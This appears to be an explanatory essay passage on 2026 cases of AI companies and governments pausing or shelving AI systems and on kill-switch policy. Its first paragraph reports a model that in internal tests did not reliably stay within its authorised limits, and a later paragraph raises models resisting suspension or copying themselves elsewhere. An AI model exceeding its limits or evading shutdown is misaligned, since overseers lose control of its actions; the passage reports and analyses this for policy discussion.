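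OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of stopping an AI system before it harms the public. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the planned release because of what the model might do. No customer had used it yet, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that people already depended on.

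In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That summer, it still paused some training environments, although OpenAI was a close rival. A company may therefore pause without a binding promise, but it may also rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes a burden, so outsiders have little assurance about what it would do in the next emergency.

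Competition also limits what one company can achieve by pausing. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis agreed with him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks opposed collective action. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Neither commitment required a company to slow down, so supporters gave up little by backing the call.

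President Trump refused to slow development. He claimed that people were conspiring to spread fear about AI getting out of control and argued that a slowdown would help China, according to the Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Yet his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models three days after their release. A government can oppose a general slowdown and still be willing to shut down one company's product. This supports Lieu's view that the two policies are compatible, but also adds to the worry that shutdown powers would be used selectively.

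The companies still controlled the systems in all these cases. No model tried to prevent the suspension or the pauses, as far as anyone has reported, and no company had to search for copies on other people's machines. Anthropic obeyed the government's order, so the case did not test how quickly a court could force a company to comply. The decisions also took days or weeks, and none shows whether an official or executive would act within minutes on ambiguous evidence.

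The record is also incomplete, because companies rarely announce that they considered a pause and decided against it. OpenAI's 27 June decision to continue the ExploitGym run became public only because the company investigated the July attack. Regulators could require developers to record every serious alarm and their reasons for continuing or stopping. After a few years, those records would show how often companies shut systems down, including when doing so would be expensive.
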